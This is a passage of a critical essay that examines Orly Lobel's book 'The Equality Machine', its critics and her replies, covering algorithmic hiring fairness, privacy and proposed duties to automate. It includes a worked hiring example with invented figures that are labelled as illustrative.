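Lobel concedes that such cycles will not arise by accident, and calls for research on when people trust algorithms too much or too little. She then asks again whether people or machines are more likely to improve, and adds that it also matters how easily others can detect the flaws of each. This is a reasonable answer for a system that somebody monitors. But software's ability to change also lets it deteriorate, and Bugga and Price say this deterioration is hard to observe. The advantage Lobel sees in machines therefore depends on a hospital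 recording results by group.

Jessica Roberts shares Lobel's optimism about health technology, but thinks its benefits will fall short without more representative data, and that lawmakers may have to compel developers to collect it. With her colleague Peter Salib, Roberts proposes a compromise. A developer could sell a product that is safe and reliable for the people represented in the existing data, but would then have a fixed time to gather data on everybody else, using the income from the first sales. As a precedent, she cites a genetic test that Myriad Genetics launched in 2018, which was accurate only for women of exclusively European ancestry. After a public outcry, the company obtained more data through the Cleveland Clinic and extended the test to all women.

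Myriad's correction shows that the second step is feasible, although Myriad was responding to public anger rather than a legal deadline. Roberts does not specify what would happen to a company that missed the deadline. The exclusion cycle suggests a further obstacle, since distrustful patients could still refuse to supply the data that the law requires a company to seek.

Better data would also not solve the problem in some of her examples. One scheduling algorithm double-booked appointments for patients who were likely to miss them. Its predictions were accurate, but patients of colour missed more appointments because of obstacles outside their control, so they were double-booked more often. Roberts suggests using a second algorithm to correct the first. In her reply, Lobel welcomes mandatory collection of representative data and connects it with her own wish to replace data minimization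 with rules against misuse. She adds only that Roberts is right to see hard choices between innovation, access, accuracy and inclusion.

In *Public-Private AI Governance Partnerships*, Elena Chachko, then a fellow at Harvard Law School, examines who would enforce such rules. Lobel recommends partnerships in which regulators support and supervise companies as they assess their own algorithms (p. 297). Chachko tests this idea against the record of technology platforms in national security. Since 2016 the platforms have designated dangerous organizations much as governments designate terrorists, and before the 2020 US elections they met regularly with officials to exchange analysis. The platforms know their own products and can detect threats in real time. But much of the exchange is secret, and both sides have reason to put stopping threats ahead of treating users fairly. Chachko finds that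 such partnerships can worsen existing biases in blacklisting and surveillance.

National security is unusually secretive, so Chachko's findings may not apply to an audit of hiring software, which a regulator could publish. She prefers formal partnerships to improvised ones, as long as outsiders can hold them to account. Lobel reads her as an ally who wants stronger regulation, and adds that governments can require platforms to adopt particular practices and must keep markets competitive. Lobel does not answer the point about secrecy or give the concrete elements of a good partnership that Chachko had asked for.

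### Equality for whom?

Matthew Bodie, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, reads *The Equality Machine* as an optimistic book about technology with a darker book beneath it. The darker one covers discriminatory hiring software, revenge porn, racist facial recognition and medicine designed around male patients, and its evidence accumulates until Bodie has trouble sharing Lobel's optimism. He also complains that she sets admirable individuals against opponents she never identifies. He thinks she should name patriarchy and white supremacy, since the data that machines learn from reflect the culture.

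Bodie's other main objection is that Lobel concentrates on race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and especially sex, and leaves economic class "somewhat in the shadows". His example is Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work that Lobel advises as a policy consultant. On page 90 she notes pay differences by sex on the platform but does not object to its treating workers as contractors. Bodie mentions her consulting role but does not claim that it influenced her.

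The criticism applies whether women or men earn more. Fiverr has published figures in which women on the platform earn 19 percent more than men on average, but comparing women's pay with men's cannot show whether freelancers of either sex earn enough, or what they lose by not being employees. Contractor status also matters for discrimination. Yang told Congress that platforms that may misclassify their workers have contributed to a growing lack of accountability for civil rights.

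Lobel grants that Bodie "fairly asks" whether her definition of equality goes far enough. She answers that she stated her social democratic values in the book and deliberately left some questions open, because societies can reasonably disagree about how to balance liberty, privacy and equality. She also quotes her article *The Law of AI for Good*, which criticizes American law for neglecting socioeconomic welfare. This shows that she cares about economic inequality, but not whether she thinks platform workers should be employees. In the reply she mentions neither Fiverr nor her work for it.

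Colleen Chien, of Santa Clara University, doubts that equality is the right goal in the first place. Chien, in *In Praise of Inequality*, gives five reasons:

- Equal treatment can preserve a gap. If one group earns $100,000 on average and another $60,000, to take an illustrative case, a 10 percent raise for everybody widens the difference from $40,000 to $44,000.
- Finding out what works requires randomized trials, which treat people differently.
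- Inequality provokes the outrage that leads to reform.
- The prospect of unequal rewards encourages innovation, and rich people and firms can pay for it.
- The proper aim is liberation, by which she means that everyone can "not only survive but thrive".

The first and fourth of these reasons conflict, since the first calls for redistribution and the fourth defends some of the inequality that redistribution would reduce. The second is hardly an objection to Lobel, who also wants experiments, and a random draw gives everyone the same chance of the better treatment. The first is more damaging. Chien thinks the tools Lobel describes for making processes more inclusive may keep things from getting much worse but are not enough to make them better.

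Lobel says that she "absolutely" subscribes to Chien's call for a more robust notion of equality than colour-blindness, and quotes the phrase about thriving. This is the part of the essay that is easiest to agree with. She does not discuss whether innovation justifies unequal rewards, or whether her tools can do more than slow a decline.

### Care robots and criticism from outside

The sharpest disagreement concerns complacency. In *On the Need For (and Difficulties of) Reaching A “Mature Position” About AI*, Oren Tamir and Tomer Kenneth, younger scholars then at Harvard and New York University, sympathize with Lobel's aim of weighing AI's risks and benefits together. They call this a "mature position", following the economist Albert Hirschman. But they suspect that her account is sometimes too optimistic.

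Their first example is robots that help care for the old and the sick. Lobel reports on page 263 that these robots improve patients' mood, encourage them to interact with one another and relieve care workers. Tamir and Kenneth accept these benefits but worry that societies that rely on robots will miss the chance to reorganize care, perhaps by giving people a larger part in it, since looking after others can teach empathy and strengthen social ties.

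Lobel treats this as a choice between gradual improvement and radical change. She concedes that relying too much on technology can make people complacent, but replies that failing to use a helpful tool is as dangerous as using an imperfect one. Her answer is strong for a patient who has no carer now, but it doesn't address the possibility that buying robots makes a government less willing to pay for carers later. Researchers could partly test this by comparing spending on staff in places that did and did not adopt the robots, but neither side offers such evidence.

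The second example is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Tamir and Kenneth say Google fired her after a dispute over an article on the risks of large language models. Gebru came to argue that companies inevitably co-opt their ethics departments, and that change has to come from outside, directed by marginalized communities. Lobel rejects this on pages 290 to 294 and holds that private power can be steered toward social ends. Tamir and Kenneth find Gebru's participatory vision attractive. They add that even if Lobel is right about companies, harsh outside criticism may be what makes them act.

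Lobel replies that she has "long rejected" the idea that people must be purely critical and remain outsiders to avoid being co-opted. She argues that criticizing is easier than building something better, and quotes Surden on how readily people imagine the worst. She warns that if too many ethical people opt out, the few who remain will shape the technology alone. She grants a role for activism "from within and without".

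That concession gives Tamir and Kenneth most of what they asked for, because they had defended outside criticism as only one part of a larger effort. The warning about opting out also fits their example badly, because Gebru had worked inside Google until, by their account, the company dismissed her. Lobel's reply does not mention Gebru or say what insiders should do once their employer has dismissed them for their criticism.

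## How Lobel answers critics in interviews and later writing

In her reply to the symposium, Lobel skipped some of the hardest points, including the one about Fiverr. Few of the people who interviewed her about the book pressed her when an answer fell short. On *SDS 636*, an episode of the SuperDataScience podcast, host Jon Krohn calls himself a techno-optimist and jokes that the conversation feeds his confirmation bias. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, the interviewer asks what the title means and why she is optimistic, but does not challenge her answers.

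Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who says he is more pessimistic about AI than Lobel, could have questioned her harder in his interview. He had already endorsed the book, and he recommends it to his readers before his first question and after her last answer. He asks whether the techlash has "a real basis". Lobel agrees that it does, and names inaccuracy, manipulation, concentrated power and lost jobs. She objects only to concerns that are "bundled, blunt, abstract". Solove doesn't ask whose concerns she means, so her complaint stays fairly general.

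In the McKinsey interview and on Future Hindsight, Lobel calls her outlook "cautiously optimistic". In *The Law of AI for Good*, she drops the qualifier and begins a disagreement with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with "Ever the optimist". Her caution is mostly about how people use technology. She told Solove that she began her research sceptical of robots for love, care and tutoring, and that regulators should help separate trustworthy AI from "snake oil".

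Lobel answers the critical books most fully on Singularity Radio's *Techno-Optimism & the Equality Machine*, whose host largely agrees with her. She says her book does not deny the bias they describe. Using radiology as an example, she says reporters dismiss a screening program because it is imperfect, or because two expert radiologists working together do slightly better, though most patients will never see two experts. If the program finds 80 tumours in 100 and the experts find 90, a hospital that employs the experts would lose by switching, while a clinic with no radiologist would gain. This usefully refines the comparative standard by measuring the program against the care a particular patient would otherwise get. It is a weaker answer to Eubanks, because the welfare applicants she describes suffered from what the state wanted the software to do.

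Mila Atmos, the host of Future Hindsight, asked harder questions than most interviewers. She raised the case of a man who uses home security cameras to control his wife. Lobel admitted that there is "no magic formula" and recommended more competition among products and better digital education from an early age, though such education would come late for someone already in that position. Atmos also asked about software that wrongly flags an employee as a harasser. Lobel replied that digital records make false accusations easier to disprove. This holds for disputes over who wrote what, but less so when a program misreads a joke. In the same interview, Lobel mistakenly attributed the preference for lacrosse players to Amazon's hiring tool, as Lemley did a few months later.

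### Selinger on equality and face-reading

Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, conducted the most searching interview with Lobel, *Is digital privacy overrated?*, which the Boston Globe published in November 2022. In the introduction, he counts himself among the critics who would ban facial recognition. The published conversation is condensed, so some of her original answers may have been fuller.

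The interviewer first asked what it means to put equality into every digital product, and Lobel said it depends on the technology's purpose. When he asked again, "What, then, is equality?", she started from anti-discrimination law, under which employers should not judge people by protected identities such as race or sex. She added distributive justice, the idea that everybody should share in the benefits of progress. As an example, she said developers could train hiring algorithms to be "more exploratory" and look beyond the kind of people a company hired before.

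These two ideas can conflict, because an employer who designs a tool to increase diversity may have to consider the identities it should ignore under the first idea. Lobel did not tell Selinger which should prevail. In her 2023 article she argues that "affirmative action" may be the wrong term for such efforts, because the Supreme Court has long read employment law as requiring employers to remove arbitrary barriers. That argument covers a tool that stops rejecting women for irrelevant reasons, but not clearly one that prefers women to equally qualified men.

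Selinger then asked whether privacy advocates were wrong to oppose software that scans applicants' facial expressions to determine their emotions. "Something can be flawed and still better ...", Lobel replied. She recalled appointment committees at which a colleague had said that a woman of colour lacked the right "affect". She proposed checking whether the technology produces more diverse results than past practice or a rival product.

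Her anecdote is a good reason to distrust committees that judge people by their manner. But it may be a better reason to stop making such judgments than to automate them. Also, a test for diversity cannot show that you can tell anything from a person's face about how they will work.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces or education, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban applies even if a system does better than the recruiters it would replace. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) objects to bans of this kind. She lists emotion recognition among the Act's prohibitions without mentioning that the ban covers only these settings, and complains that the Act offers no corresponding path to automation where AI could protect people from human failings.

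Lobel accepts some limits on technology that do not depend on how well it performs. When Selinger asked whether universities should screen professors' teaching material for bias, she said it was reasonable to keep the technology out, because academic freedom matters more there.

### Testing the standard on a hiring tool

This example uses invented figures to show how the comparative standard would work in hiring. Two groups of 1,000 people apply to an employer with 320 places. In each group, 300 applicants would do the job well. Recruiters and the tool are equally good at spotting ability, so 60 percent of the people they choose from either group would do the job well. A lottery would choose applicants regardless of ability.

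| Who chooses | Chosen from group A | Chosen from group B | B's rate divided by A's | Capable people chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 200 (20%) | 120 (12%) | 0.60 | 192 |
| Tool | 170 (17%) | 150 (15%) | 0.88 | 192 |
| Lottery | 160 (16%) | 160 (16%) | 1.00 | 96 |

The tool is better than the recruiters by Lobel's standard, because it finds as many capable people and treats the two groups more equally. But the lottery scores best on the check she offered Selinger, which was whether the results are diverse. Face-reading software that learned nothing relevant to the job could pass that check while choosing half as many capable people. An employer would also have to measure how well the people it hired performed, and even then it would learn nothing about the people it rejected.

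The table also covers only one employer. The recruiters choose 72 of the 300 capable people in group B, and the tool chooses 90, so a capable applicant from that group has a 76 percent chance of rejection by the recruiters and a 70 percent chance with the tool. If she applies to five such employers and their recruiters judge her independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.76 to the fifth power, or about 25 percent. If all five use the same tool and it always gives her the same score, the chance is still 70 percent.

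The tool is therefore fairer at each employer, yet it makes her almost three times as likely to end up with nothing. The real difference would probably be smaller, because recruiters share prejudices and because the applicants the tool selects can each accept only one job, which leaves places for others. But Lobel lists scalability among the things to compare between machines and people, and a widely used tool repeats its mistakes at every employer that uses it.

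An average also doesn't show what a rejected applicant can do about an error. WorkRise's *If Left Unchecked, Algorithmic Decisionmaking Could Perpetuate Workplace Bias* describes applicants for hourly jobs who may never encounter a human manager. Many governments have endorsed some right to a human decision. The 2026 paper *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to have a person review an automated decision, a right to opt out of automation, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions entirely. Review is the easiest to reconcile with Lobel's view, because the tool still decides first. Review would even improve accuracy if reviewers corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

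An applicant can't ask for a review unless she knows that software rejected her. In *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?*, Lobel (2024) opposes a general right to know this and thinks disclosure should depend on what it is meant to achieve. She cites an experiment in which doctors received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. People had written all the advice, but radiologists rated it lower when a label attributed it to AI. Such a label can therefore lead a professional to disregard good advice.

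That evidence barely applies to job applicants. A rejected applicant does not choose whether to follow the software's advice, and telling her afterwards that software was used cannot make the decision less accurate. Lobel recognizes that disclosure lets people demand that a human decide instead, but she gives no separate weight to its use in finding and correcting mistakes.

### Privacy and the case for more data

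When Selinger asked Lobel whether she was saying that the value of privacy is overstated, she answered yes. She sees privacy as one value among many and thought the pandemic had shown the harm of putting it first. In her view, governments should have run a mandatory, centralized system of digital contact tracing. She gave no evidence in the interview that compulsion would have worked. Such a system would also have missed many people without smartphones, whose absence from data is one of her main worries.

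In *The Problem With Too Much Data Privacy*, published in Time magazine nine days after the book came out, Lobel (2022) argues at greater length that the law should regulate the misuse of data instead of banning its collection. By then, about 20 American cities and counties had banned government use of facial recognition. Lobel accepts that the technology has led to false arrests, especially of people from minorities, but argues that bans stall work to make it more accurate and block good uses, such as finding missing children by matching photographs that software has aged.

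Lobel's strongest evidence that privacy can harm the people it is meant to protect comes from hiring. "Ban-the-box" rules restrict employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Lobel cites research suggesting that the rules increased racial discrimination in some cities, perhaps because employers who could not see applicants' records used race to guess who had one. In her 2023 article she adds that people can lose public services when nobody collects data about them. For example, some cities find potholes through a phone app that detects when a car hits one, so repairs may take longer on streets where fewer people have smartphones.

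Lobel hopes that anonymization and synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, will ease the conflict. They could help with the pothole app or medical research. They help much less with facial recognition, because a system that finds a missing child has to identify her, and the same system can identify a protester.

The strongest privacy objection starts from a point Lobel shares with many privacy scholars, that consent is largely a fiction because few people read the forms they accept. She also cites the "privacy paradox", the finding that people readily give up data in return for some benefit. But Richards and Hartzog (2017) explain this behaviour differently in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, published five years before her book. They argue that most people are vastly less powerful than the companies and governments that control their data, and lack ways to protect themselves.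 If so, clicking "accept" shows little about what people value.

*Privacy's Trust Gap* also rejects the idea of privacy as a matter of individual choice, and calls for law and product design that make data handling safe for everyone. Lobel mainly criticizes privacy as an individual's right to be left alone, so much of her argument does not apply to the paper's version. The two sides could agree on rules against misuse, but would find it harder to agree on who bears the risk when those rules fail. An applicant may never find out that an employer has misused their data, a risk that does not arise if the employer never collects it.

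Lobel is more hopeful about the institutions involved. On Future Hindsight, she proposed replacing Big Brother with a friendly "sister or cousin" who corrects for centuries of discrimination. In the later article, she says this depends on "democratic trust", but it is doubtful whether that trust exists in the places that banned facial recognition.

### From a human in the loop to a duty to automate

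After the book came out, Lobel drew stronger legal conclusions from the same premises. The book warns against too much faith in human oversight. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), she proposes a right to an automated decision, a matching duty to automate, and a ban on human intervention where it would bring back error and bias. She also proposes a right to "data maximization", meaning complete and connected datasets, as a counterpart to data minimization. *Automation Rights* (2024) focuses on the duty to automate and lists fields for applying it, such as pay, child welfare and public records.

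Lobel has good reasons to doubt that human oversight always helps. The 2023 article cites a survey that found 41 American laws and proposals requiring human involvement in decisions. It also cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who warn that combining people with machines can bring out the worst of both. For instance, an inattentive driver may not be ready to take back control from an automated car. Lobel infers that the law should sometimes keep people out of decisions. Another possible response is to design the handover with more warning and time.

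Her favourite precedent is aviation. International rules allow planes to fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She uses this against Kahneman, who predicted that people would demand self-driving cars far safer than human drivers. The example shows that passengers accept automation in a dangerous situation. But airliners still have pilots supervising the autopilot, so automation has not removed people altogether.

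She does not always apply her own standard, either. To show the promise of self-driving cars, she cites an official estimate that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes. That estimate does not measure how often self-driving cars crash, and they may make new kinds of error.

Her proposal is more convincing where the law has already settled what a person is owed. In one of her examples, which she takes from Colleen Chien, some Americans qualify to have their criminal records cleared but must first complete the paperwork. The state could clear the records automatically. Few people would object to removing the human decision, and errors would be fairly easy to correct. Criminal sentencing is a much harder case. Lobel writes that algorithms reduce racial bias in sentencing overall, but judges and legislators also disagree about what a sentence is for.

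Lobel wants to consider whether a machine is safe separately from what happens to the workers it replaces. She supports the California governor's 2023 and 2024 vetoes of bills requiring human operators in self-driving trucks. For displaced workers she recommends retraining, taxation and social welfare, which partly answers Bodie's complaint about economic class. But a duty to automate could take effect long before a legislature paid for any of these. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* makes the opposing case, arguing in part that some people are much less able than others to cope when automation fails.

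A legal duty would also need a rule for deciding when a machine is better overall. *The Case for Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024), a short post from September, lists seven factors to compare, including the protection of equality and privacy. The longer essay, dated December, lists six: performance, scale and access, explainability, the ability to detect failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. It no longer lists equality and privacy as a separate item. The change may be accidental, since Lobel defends equal treatment elsewhere in the essay. Neither version explains what to do when a machine is better on some factors and worse on others. The employer in the hiring example could not tell from either list whether a narrower gap between the groups outweighs the risk of the same applicant being rejected everywhere.
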